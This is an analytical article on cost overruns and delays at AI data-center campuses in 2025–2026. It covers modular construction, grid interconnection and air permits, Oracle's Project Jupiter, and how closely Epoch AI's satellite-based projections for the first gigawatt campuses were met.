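In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the theory on their database. Of the projects built from modular units, 8.3 percent ran more than 50 percent over budget, compared with 18.7 percent of all others. The average overrun was 12 percent for the modular group and 54 percent for the rest.

The modular group consists of 612 projects: solar farms, transmission lines, wind farms and pipelines. Pipelines account for 437 of them, so the "modular" result is mostly about pipelines. Fifty-one of the 612 projects exceeded the 50 percent mark, and 42 of those were pipelines.

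The larger problem is that the researchers chose the modular group after seeing the results. They ranked all 23 project types from lowest to highest average overrun, noticed on "visual inspection" that the types at the top looked modular, and classified the top four as modular. They then tested whether those four did better than the other 19. The four were bound to do better on average, because they already had the lowest average overruns.

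Naming those four types after seeing the results proves very little. It would have been an impressive prediction beforehand, because only one of the 8,855 ways to choose four types out of 23 picks the best four. The idea is older than the paper, since Flyvbjerg linked modularity to good results in 2023 in both *How Big Things Get Done* and Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. But his ranking then came from the same database, with solar, transmission and wind already in the top three places.

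The researchers acknowledge that the weakest part of the test is how it classifies projects by modularity. They wanted to compare each project type's degree of modularity with its overruns, but modularity has no generally accepted measure, so they sorted project types into two categories, modular and other. They concede that roads and thermal power plants, which they classed as other, also have modular elements. Pipelines, classed as modular, ran over by 14 percent on average and roads by 15 percent, so project types on either side of the line can differ by only one percentage point.

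Moving that line makes less difference than one might expect. The figures below come from regrouping the paper's own numbers.

| Types counted as modular | Projects | Share above 1.5 | Share of all other projects above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, transmission, wind | 175 | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| The same plus pipelines (the paper's group) | 612 | 8.3% | 18.7% |
| The same plus pipelines and roads | 2,698 | 9.6% | 20.9% |

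So the result doesn't depend on pipelines, and leaving them out makes the modular group look better.

The reported statistics also contain an error, or at least omit something. For the gap in large overruns, the paper gives a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 4.55 with a p-value below 0.001. (The Kruskal-Wallis test compares groups by ranking their values, and the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were alike.) With two groups, a statistic of 4.55 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, and a p-value below 0.001 would need a statistic of at least 10.8.

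This probably doesn't matter much. A standard test of 8.3 percent against 18.7 percent, with these sample sizes, gives a statistic of about 42 and a p-value far below 0.001. The 4.55 may be a misprint or come from a different comparison, such as the size of the overruns among projects that had already passed 50 percent. Either way, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, though a p-value can't correct for choosing the groups after seeing the results.

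Better support comes from outside Flyvbjerg's database. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues at Boston University studied 662 energy projects and also found that solar and transmission had the best construction record, often finishing early or below the expected cost. Wind did well too, but gas-fired power plants had significant average overruns in both time and cost. That is bad news for campuses that build their own gas plants. It also differs from Flyvbjerg's data, where fossil-fuel plants rank just behind the modular types.

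Neither dataset shows why solar farms and transmission lines do well. They are modular, but they also stand above ground, where builders meet fewer surprises, and they use familiar technology. AI campuses are also built above ground, but only some of their technology is familiar.

A fairer test would compare modular and bespoke projects of the same type. Saïd Business School, Flyvbjerg's former department at Oxford, cites the Madrid Metro, whose builders repeated one plain station design and beat the industry's average cost and completion time. This example is closer to an AI developer's choice, because rail and tunnel projects normally overrun badly and Madrid's builders chose to standardize. However, it is a single success picked by an advocate. Until someone collects twenty or thirty such comparisons, it is reasonable to think that modularity helps, but not to expect a campus to match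 the 1 percent overrun of solar farms.

### Build times in 2025

If modular methods work for data centers, the effects should already be visible in construction times. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) has the most useful figures. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of energy and construction projects, followed 138 American data centers due to open in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts, about 82 percent of what the country added that year.

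SynMax found that the median build was five months shorter than in its earlier data. Large campuses finished at least as quickly as smaller facilities, so the company advises planners to stop allowing extra time for larger projects. It credits standard designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures.

The finding on size contradicts one of the main reasons to expect trouble at AI campuses, which is that bigger dams overrun more. But the sample offers little evidence about gigawatt campuses, because its 138 projects total nine gigawatts, an average of 65 megawatts each. It also includes few smaller projects for comparison, since 94 percent of it was "large-scale hyperscale". If that percentage refers to the number of projects, only about eight fell outside that category.

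SynMax included only projects that had broken ground, and it expects most of the capacity announced for 2026 to miss that year. It also left out very fast builds and extreme delays when it calculated medians. A few extreme cases hardly move a median, so this omission doesn't matter much to a planner who wants a typical build time. But it removes the projects that would be most informative about whether delays have a fat tail.

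The sample may be further biased toward fast projects. SynMax compares the sample's 9 gigawatts with the capacity added in 2025, which suggests that most of the 138 projects opened that year. If so, the sample might leave out projects that were due in 2025 but slipped into 2026, and these would tend to be slower.

More importantly, SynMax measured how long construction took, not whether buildings opened when their developers had promised. It also didn't compare modular builds with conventional ones, so its explanation for the five months is the opinion of a company that sells forecasts. Meta has repeated building designs for years, but its 11 projects in the sample took longer on average to build than the industry's, which is slight evidence against that explanation.

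The study is still good evidence that builders got faster in 2025, even though shortages of labor and equipment should have slowed them down. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AI campuses are as prone to overruns and delays as dams.

### Meta's fabric structures

Meta also built the fastest project in SynMax's sample by housing AI chips in tents, which are metal frames with a stretched fabric skin. Each tent covers about 125,000 square feet. At the site SynMax describes, workers began clearing land on April 27, 2025, and the first structures were standing eight weeks later.

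The best-known tents are at Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio. The first five permanent buildings there took two to three years, while a tent takes about three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*. The article also reports that the research company Cleanview has counted three Meta sites that use tents.

However, a finished tent can't run as a data center until it has power. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a dated record of the campus from satellite and drone images, shows that five tents in the north of the site had roofs by January 18, 2026. At the end of August they looked complete but still had no power, and Epoch AI expected them to start up around the end of November. Another six also looked finished by August, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to run until July 2028, when their gas plant should be ready.

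The tents are excellent modules as buildings, but each set of six depends on one gas plant. If the plant is late, all six tents are late, however quickly the fabric goes up, so their delays have a correlation of 1 in the formula above.

The tents also save time by leaving out equipment. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) explains that a normal Meta building can draw power through either of two sets of switchgear, while a tent has only one. When a fault or maintenance shuts that set down, the whole tent, with about 30 megawatts of servers, loses power. The region's other buildings don't have enough spare capacity to cover a loss that size, so a badly placed service could fail across the whole region. The paper also mentions an excavator that damaged a power pole and forced Meta to switch off a data center.

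This trade may be sensible for training AI models, because training can restart from a saved copy of the model, but it changes the project's scope. A developer who promised a building with two power feeds and delivered a tent with one on the same date met the schedule partly by delivering less. SynMax treats the tents as outliers for a similar reason, citing their special purpose and higher operational risk.

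### When the chips change during construction

The main objection to the modular case is that the standard unit may change before a campus is finished. A solar panel ordered next year will fit the same frame as one ordered today, but AI racks have changed much faster. CMiC's *Why Data Centers Break Traditional Construction Forecasting* puts Nvidia's GB200 racks at 120 kilowatts and designs now in planning at up to a megawatt. CMiC, which sells construction software, adds that changing IT plans are one reason data centers have more change orders than other buildings.

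Meta made such a change in late 2022, when it stopped work to redesign its data centers for AI, affecting a dozen sites under construction, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era* reports that Meta canceled some facilities where construction workers had already arrived. Meta said the new design would cost 31 percent less and take half as long to build, and that the time saved might bring capacity online around the original dates. Presumably so many sites stopped at once because they shared a design, which is the disadvantage of repeating one.

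Even careful redesign couldn't keep up with changes in the hardware. By September 2025 Meta was using older halls with no liquid cooling to house groups of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and each group drew about 140 kilowatts. It had to add four racks of cooling equipment for every two racks of chips. Meta complained that hardware companies could no longer tell what rack or power specification to design for.

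Similar changes have delayed at least one large AI site. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that a campus in Denton would finish several months late. CoreWeave, a cloud company, planned to lease the campus to OpenAI. Storms and design revisions both contributed to the delay, and the builder, Core Scientific, had disclosed that some of its design changes were meant to improve chip performance. Nobody has published how much of the delay came from each cause.

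Modular construction makes this problem worse in one respect, because a factory needs a final design before it starts, while a crew that wires a hall by hand can change the layout halfway through. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that customizing a module adds about eight weeks. Developers may also have to choose electrical equipment before they know which chips it will serve, because switchgear and transformers take so long to arrive.

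Builders reply that only the connections have to stay the same. This is a good answer, and it is close to Baldwin and Clark's idea of design rules, which let anything inside a module change as long as the module still fits its neighbors. The developer Aligned uses the same power equipment and chilled-water loop in every hall but varies the cooling near the racks, from air for racks of up to about 50 kilowatts to liquid for racks above 350 kilowatts. Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* similarly argues for standardizing connections and choosing equipment as late as possible.

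The reply holds as long as the new racks stay within the building's limits. Google's Brazos unit, for example, adds liquid cooling to an old air-cooled hall without new plumbing, but Google Cloud rates it for about 60 kilowatts per rack, roughly half what a current Nvidia rack needs. Allowing for larger changes costs money. Alan Duong, who led Meta's redesign, admitted to DCD that Meta was spending more capital to leave room for later changes.

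A campus's schedule depends heavily on when the rack design changes, which happens less often than new chips arrive. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips use the same rack design as the previous generation. Several cloud executives told Phoebe Liu of The Information that they expected the new racks to be much easier to install than the Grace Blackwell racks, which caused much trouble in 2025. A campus that moves from Grace Blackwell to Rubin should therefore lose little time.

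The next rack, Kyber, is a bigger change. It holds 144 chip packages instead of 72, and Nvidia says its partners are preparing data centers that run on 800-volt direct current to support it. SemiAnalysis found that electrical designs for 800 volts were not yet standard. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes manufacturing problems that may delay Kyber by more than a year, though Nvidia responded that its roadmap was "intact". A delay would give builders more time to repeat the current unit, but it would hurt any developer who had already designed a 2027 building around Kyber.

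A rack change doesn't have to ruin a whole campus. Suppose the eight buildings from the earlier example cost $1.5 billion each, and the rack changes when four are finished. If new power and cooling equipment adds 20 percent to the cost of each remaining building, the campus goes over budget by $1.2 billion, or 10 percent, while the first four buildings keep earning revenue with the older chips. That overrun is much smaller than the ones megaprojects are notorious for.

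## The case that power and permits, not construction, set the date

The second group of tents at Meta's Prometheus campus looked finished in August 2026, but it may stand idle until its gas plant is ready in July 2028. If most campuses end up like this, neither optimistic builders nor modular design has much effect on when they open. The opening date depends on whichever comes last:

opening date = the later of (buildings ready, power ready)

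Suppose the buildings take 18 months, the power takes 48, and work on both starts on the same day. The campus opens in month 48. Modular methods that cut construction to 12 months wouldn't bring the opening forward. Construction could overrun its schedule by 150 percent, far more than the average dam does, and still finish in month 45, before the power is ready. If the buildings were finished early, the developer would pay interest on them while they earned nothing.

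A long wait for power makes a campus late only if the wait grows after the investment decision or the promised date never allowed for it. A developer who allows four years for a grid connection and gets it in four years is on schedule. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven between 2022 and 2024. An owner who committed money in 2022 and allowed two years could open five years late, even if construction went to plan.

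### How a campus gets a grid connection

Grid interconnection covers all the studies, approvals and construction that a utility needs before it can supply a site. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, trace the process and where it gets stuck. In outline:

1. The developer applies to the utility or grid operator, giving the site, the amount of power and the date.
2. The operator checks whether the project is serious. Operators traditionally served applicants in order of arrival, which encouraged developers to apply before they had firm plans. Britain, Germany and Texas now give priority to projects that are ready to build.
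3. Engineers work out how much spare capacity the local lines and substations have, and compare it with the most the campus could draw when demand peaks.
4. The two sides agree on the terms, including who pays for any upgrades.
5. The utility orders equipment and builds the lines and substations that the campus needs.
6. Both sides test the connection, and the campus has to meet the operator's technical rules before it can run.

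The studies are slow partly because each utility sets its own requirements and spends time tracking down missing data. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a consistent US method for large loads. Speculative applications add to the queue. In Texas, a substantial share of the projects planned for after 2026 had not submitted the required studies. Ghosh and colleagues don't expect the process to improve much for two or three years.

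Song and colleagues put data center construction at 18 to 36 months and the grid work at 5 to 10 years. That difference is the core of the case, but the grid range overstates the wait in some places. By their own figures, going from planning to connection takes 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, 5 in Atlanta, 2.5 in Dallas and 2 in Mumbai. A campus that takes three years to build would probably wait for power in Virginia, but near Dallas the power could be ready first.

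### Waiting for equipment

Equipment lead times explain much of the wait, and some also affect campuses that never connect to the grid. Most of the lead times below come from Ghosh and colleagues, but the figure for large turbines comes from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, November 2026).

| Item | Lead time in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
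| Medium-voltage breakers | 4–6 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 |
| Battery systems | 9–15 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 |
| Switchgear | 12–24 or longer | McKinsey's *The capex crucible* |
| Small turbines based on aircraft engines | 18–24 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 |
| High-voltage breakers | 12–57 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 |
| Main substation transformers | 36–52 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 |
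| New gas turbines for power plants | 48–84 | Newkirk and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Complete grid connection | 48–60 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 |

These estimates are rough. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf give a wait of two to three years for power transformers, while Ghosh and colleagues give three to more than four. For high-voltage breakers, the range matters more for schedules than any average, because a developer who plans for 12 months and waits 57 is delayed almost four years by one component.

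### Power plants on the campus

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating power at the campus. The usual large gas turbines have the longest lead times in the table, so developers have turned to smaller machines.

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to generate electricity, and each produces about 30 to 60 megawatts. Some arrive nearly complete, and a crew can have one ready within a day of delivery. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns gasoline, and produce about 5 to 18 megawatts each. Ghosh and colleagues suggest combining the two types to ease the wait for turbines, but give no lead time for the engines. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

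Turbines and engines also need batteries, because a campus's demand can swing within milliseconds when thousands of chips pause together during AI training, while a turbine changes its output by about 10 to 15 percent a minute. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose a plant of turbines and batteries that can run a campus after about 24 months. The main transformer would follow at about 36 months and the grid connection at 48 to 60.

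Cleanview found that OpenAI's partners in the Stargate program are building 6.8 gigawatts of on-site generation, more than any other AI company's partners. Most of it is at three sites. Crusoe ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines for Abilene, totaling more than a gigawatt. The developer Vantage ordered over 670 reciprocating engines, totaling 2.58 gigawatts, for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Project Jupiter in New Mexico is to have 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, whose products had mostly served sites of a few megawatts.

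The volume of orders has lengthened the wait for the smaller machines too. On-site plants also need a gas supply and, usually, an air permit. In Texas the permit can be a formality. Crusoe applied for a 360-megawatt plant at Abilene and had approval six days later. Developers in New Mexico and New Jersey have had a much harder time.

### What a month is worth

To examine why developers go to this trouble, Newkirk and colleagues modeled four ways of powering a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The data center needs about 131 megawatts at its peak. The options were a grid connection, a gas plant with diesel backup, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. One of the solar designs distributes direct current, which the panels produce and the chips use, so it loses less power and needs less equipment.

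For each option the study calculates a speed-adjusted cost of electricity:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of the power supply + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The model discounts costs and electricity at 7 percent a year. It values lost computing at $2.40 for each hour a chip sits idle, which was the rental price of an H100. In the model, solar takes two years to build, gas takes about four, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five, depending on the region.

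At that price, each month of delay costs $175 million. Solar power with direct current costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, against about 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. For this data center, not counting cooling, the difference is about $170 million a year, or roughly the cost of one month of delay.

In the study, when speed is taken into account, solar with direct current is the cheapest option at 85 percent of locations, the grid at 15 percent, and gas almost nowhere. If a gas plant takes only three years, solar's share falls to about 56 percent and gas's rises to 35 percent.

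The study's ranking is less convincing than its conclusion about the value of speed. The model allows three years for any gas turbine to be delivered, though Ghosh and colleagues put small ones at 18 to 24 months. It also assumes that developers can find enough land for solar panels without delay and that direct-current equipment is available at scale, though according to the study it is not yet. The figures for grid waits are based on power plants seeking connections, not data centers.

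Valuing lost computing at its full rental price also overstates the advantage of the faster options. A developer who hasn't yet bought the chips loses only the profit on them, because the money for them hasn't been spent. Solar and the grid break even at $1.61 per chip-hour at the median location, so the grid beats solar in most places if profit is less than two-thirds of the rent. Even so, a developer who is months behind should be willing to pay several times the normal price for power, and Oracle has considered doing that at Project Jupiter.

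### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, close to the Mexican border. BorderPlex Digital Assets is developing it, Oracle will be the tenant, and OpenAI plans to use it. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) puts the project's stated value at up to $165 billion.

The original plan was to generate power on site with gas turbines and diesel generators. The gas would come through a new pipeline across state land, but the New Mexico State Land Office blocked it in March 2026. According to ConstructConnect, the office denied five applications, including the pipeline's right-of-way and a lease for a meter station. Staff at the federal energy regulator then objected to the pipeline company's April filing because it lacked required historic preservation documents.

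On April 27 the project withdrew its air permit applications for the gas plant. The same day, Oracle (2026) announced that fuel cells would replace the turbines and diesel generators. The change promised cleaner air, but it required a new air permit. Fuel cells also run on gas, so although they are highly modular, they all still depend on the same pipeline, which is less than 18 miles long.

The pipeline's date then slipped from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) says this happened because the state had twice refused the route. *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns* (Hess, 2026) reported in July that the data center's costs were higher than expected because of local concerns about its energy needs.

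Project Jupiter's air permit was also delayed. The public hearing was postponed to September (KANW, *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled*, 2026). On August 23 the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process (Davis, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*, 2026). By September 1 the court had refused to let part of the process resume (Bowling, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). On September 17 it lifted its order unanimously and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026).

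That same month Oracle warned that power might come late. It sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause covering events outside a party's control. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if delays affected the planned 2028 launch, and was not pulling out. In October Oracle was considering trucking in gas at about four times the price of pipeline gas. It had already powered a data center near Salt Lake City with trucked gas for more than a year.

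Construction of the power plant had still not begun in mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the permit timetable unrealistic. On November 5, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that for the first time the developers themselves had asked for more time, while the buildings they had already put up had no power.

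Jupiter is a very clear example of buildings waiting for power, but it doesn't show that the delay was outside the developers' control. They chose a route across land whose owner could refuse, a federal filing lacked required documents, and changing the design meant restarting the air permit process. Contracts also give companies a reason to blame outside events, since a tenant can't claim force majeure for the consequences of its own bad planning. Oracle has kept its 2028 date, so the campus is not yet late by that measure.

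### The air permit in New Jersey

Nebius, a cloud company, is building a data center in New Jersey for Microsoft. Cleanview reports that Nebius and its development partner secured 400 megawatts of engines from a Norwegian company that makes them for cruise ships. That solved the equipment problem, but the partner also needed an air permit, and by June 2026 opponents or regulators had repeatedly blocked its attempts to get one. The site was due to open later that year.

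How long approval takes depends heavily on which permit the plant needs. American rules classify new sources of pollution as minor or major by how much they could emit, and major sources face a much longer review. The partner wanted a minor permit, but if the engines count as a major source, Cleanview expects approval to take years, if it comes at all. This risk is hard to show in a developer's schedule because the delay will probably be either short or very long.

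### Local opposition and moratoria

Opposition to data centers grew more organized in 2026. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that at least 47 large American data center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval that year by mid-October. That count includes projects that had trouble finding power or money as well as those that faced opposition. It is also hard to interpret without the total number of large projects.

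Governments, courts and utilities have used quite different powers against these projects. The examples from outside New Mexico come from Song and colleagues.

| Action | What it stops |
|---|---|
| New Mexico State Land Office's refusals | A gas pipeline and meter station on state land |
| New Mexico Supreme Court's order, August 23 to September 17 | The state's work on Jupiter's air permit |
| A utility authority's 12-month suspension near Detroit | Water supply to one data center |
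| Detroit City Council's resolution against unrestricted water use by data centers | Nothing by itself, because it states the council's position |
| Grid operators' pauses in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands | New applications for grid connections |
| Amsterdam's pause | New data center projects |

Of these actions, only Amsterdam's bans construction. A developer can lose its water, gas or grid connection and still legally finish the buildings, which is one way campuses end up complete but unusable. Pauses on new applications tend to help projects that applied earlier, because no new applicants can compete with them for capacity.

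### Developers who secured power early

Some developers who planned ahead have clearly done better than the rest, so developers' choices also affect the date. Crusoe applied for its permit at Abilene five months before the public had heard of Stargate, and ordered its first ten turbines in December 2024. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which uses the grid, reached a gigawatt before Abilene did. So a grid connection can be faster than on-site generation when the developer has the right site and starts early enough.

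The advice to reserve early can't work for every developer at once, because turbines, transformers and well-connected sites are limited. A developer who reserves one early leaves a longer wait for the next developer. Early orders can explain why some campuses open on time, but until manufacturers and utilities expand, those orders don't shorten the average wait.

Flexible power use could let the existing grid serve more data centers. Grid operators usually assume that a data center will draw its full load when demand peaks each year, but the grid has spare capacity most of the time. Song and colleagues cite an analysis in which the United States could connect 76 gigawatts of new demand, about a tenth of its current peak, with 0.25 percent curtailment. That figure probably means 0.25 percent of the new users' annual consumption, equal to about 22 hours at full power. Song and colleagues describe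 it as a share of peak demand, but that would be only about 2 gigawatts.

A small experiment suggests that AI data centers can make such cuts. For *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran a mix of AI jobs on 96 Nvidia chips in London for five days while grid companies sent requests to use less power. Software slowed or paused low-priority jobs in response, and the system met all of the more than 200 power targets. It cut consumption by about 30 percent within 40 seconds of a surprise request, and held reductions of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours while the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed.

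The cluster drew only 130 kilowatts, about 1/7,700 of a gigawatt. Several of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes the software. A campus devoted to a single urgent training run would also have fewer low-priority jobs to pause. The result is still encouraging, because the power reductions came from ordinary AI work and needed no extra generators.

A shorter wait for power depends on grid operators accepting data centers' promises to take cuts when supply is short. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, published plans in January 2026 to let large users connect on those terms before it has finished upgrading the network. It also proposed a faster route for those who bring their own generation. These rules could remove the wait for new transmission lines. A data center campus would still need its own substation, whose main transformer takes three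 to four years to arrive.

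## Whether the first gigawatt campuses were finished on time

In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that five American campuses would each reach one gigawatt of facility power during 2026. None of the five reached it in the projected month, even though all of them already had chips running and short forecasts about half-built sites should be the easiest to get right.

| Campus | Projected for | Reached one gigawatt | Slip | Company's own date |
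|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | None known |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | Up to 4 months | 12 months from the start of work |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | No, and probably too small to | Not a delay | None known |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by early December | At least 7 months | "Online" in 2026 |
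| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026, unconfirmed | 4 months | Last buildings in late 2026 |

The dates in the third column are estimates too. They come from Epoch AI's later records of each site, with IT power converted to facility power.

These projections came from Epoch AI, an outsider, so a missed date can mean either that the builders were slow or that the projection was wrong. The companies' own dates would be a better test, but few are precise. The clearest is from xAI, which projected that it would build Colossus 2 in 12 months but took up to 15.5 months.

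The delays of two to four months aren't directly comparable to Flyvbjerg's 45 percent for dams. Dam delays are counted from the decision to build, while these are counted from November 2025, by which time most of the work was done and any earlier delays were already in the forecast. From November, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 took about twice as long to reach a gigawatt as Epoch AI expected, and Abilene took about 40 percent longer. Counted from the first land clearing, the delays were roughly 10 percent for New Carlisle, 30 percent for Colossus 2 and 15 percent for Abilene.

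### Measuring a campus from above

Epoch AI first looks for cleared land and new roofs in free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over about every three days. It then buys sharper images and counts the cooling machines and their fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products turns that count into power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

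The overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates that they provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

If a company has disclosed its chips, there is a more reliable method:

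IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in the filing for its share sale that the first group of chips at Colossus 2 drew about 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's record lists 239 megawatts, which is 210 multiplied by 1.14 to cover networking and other equipment.

A data center's true capacity could be half or twice the cooling method's estimate, depending on how hard the cooling machines run, although in the cases Epoch AI could check, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch AI once estimated the capacity of a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one type of cooling machine for another. It can't use the method on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible cooling equipment outside.

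Dates are harder to estimate than sizes, so Epoch AI often has to rely on its rule of 150 days from roof to operation. Many cars parked neatly beside a building suggest that it is running, while trucks and construction equipment suggest that crews are still at work. Infrared drone video is much better evidence. At Prometheus in August 2026, it showed heat rising from the roof vents of four of the six southern tents. About 69 percent of the turbine capacity at the adjacent power plant was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating.

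Because capacity arrives in large blocks, an error in a campus's estimated size can also shift its estimated completion date. By Epoch AI's estimates, New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March, but by only 9 percent. If its buildings are a tenth smaller than estimated, it didn't pass a gigawatt until two more opened around October, and the delay was nine months. The buildings could also be larger. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts the first seven at about 525 megawatts, a tenth above Epoch AI's figure. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. The campus needs seven buildings of that size to pass a gigawatt, but at 170 megawatts each it would need only six and would have passed in September.

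Other trackers don't always agree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth among the largest campuses, while Epoch AI listed it as the first to reach a gigawatt. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to read the satellite images.

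So a two-month slip at a single site is within the range of error, but five misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way, even though one was mostly a mistake about size.

### New Carlisle

The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic went from farmland to more than a gigawatt in about 25 months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 9, 2024. Seven buildings were running by June 2025, four more by December, and another five by March 23, 2026, which brought the site to 910 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.09 gigawatts for the whole facility. Cleanview, using its own satellite analysis, also concluded that the campus passed a gigawatt in March.

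Amazon describes an even faster project in Indiana. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were operating within seven months. The same seven buildings took 16 months from land clearing to Epoch AI's date for their opening. The article also calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when it had seven of its 30 planned buildings.

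Several things probably sped up construction at New Carlisle. Amazon reused a building design it already knew, ran the campus on grid power, and cooled it with outside air, so crews didn't have to install rows of chillers. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* reports that the project was also on a fast track for approvals. Amazon owns the campus and uses its own Trainium chips there, so fewer companies had to coordinate their schedules. Nobody has measured how much each factor helped, but New Carlisle is the best evidence so far that repeating a building design can get a campus to a gigawatt quickly.

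Construction has since slowed. Buildings 17 and 18 had nearly finished roofs in December 2025, but Epoch AI doesn't count them as operational until October 2026, because the generators and cooling units around them were still incomplete in June. It expects the next 14 buildings in March 2028. That date may be too early, because it is based on foundations being visible in May 2026, while the June 3 entry in the same record describes the land as bare.

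### The Colossus sites

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has built two AI data centers in Memphis. Epoch AI dates the first, Colossus 1, to September 2024, when it had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and says that figure had doubled by February 2025.

Work on Colossus 2 also began in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that crews were clearing land next to an existing building on February 28. The first 110,000 chips were running less than eight months later. Another 110,000 followed by April 2026 and 220,000 more by mid-June, bringing the total to 946 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.3 gigawatts of facility power. The campus could have passed a gigawatt of facility power at any point between April and mid-June. Epoch AI put the campus's IT power at 1,246 megawatts by the end of November, ahead of New Carlisle.

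Musk had announced a gigawatt of capacity much earlier. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the time. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have thought that xAI had roughly kept to its 12-month schedule.

xAI saved some construction by starting with an existing building, but its approach to power probably mattered more. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines there without permits. Cleanview reports that the state regulator confirmed 46 "temporary-mobile" turbines, while its own count from mid-May satellite images was 59. When the NAACP asked for an emergency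 order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

If the plaintiffs are right, xAI avoided the permit delay by going ahead without the permits. That makes Colossus 2 a poor guide for other developers and especially for lenders, who would not want a court to be able to shut down the campus.

### Fayetteville and Prometheus

Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, missed its projection mostly because it is smaller than Epoch AI first thought. Developer QTS began clearing land in April 2023, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the site started operating in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, all four of Microsoft's buildings were running by June 2026 with 636 megawatts of IT power, or between 0.76 and 0.89 gigawatts for the whole facility. Epoch AI, which had called the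 site a "borderline" case in November, projects no further growth.

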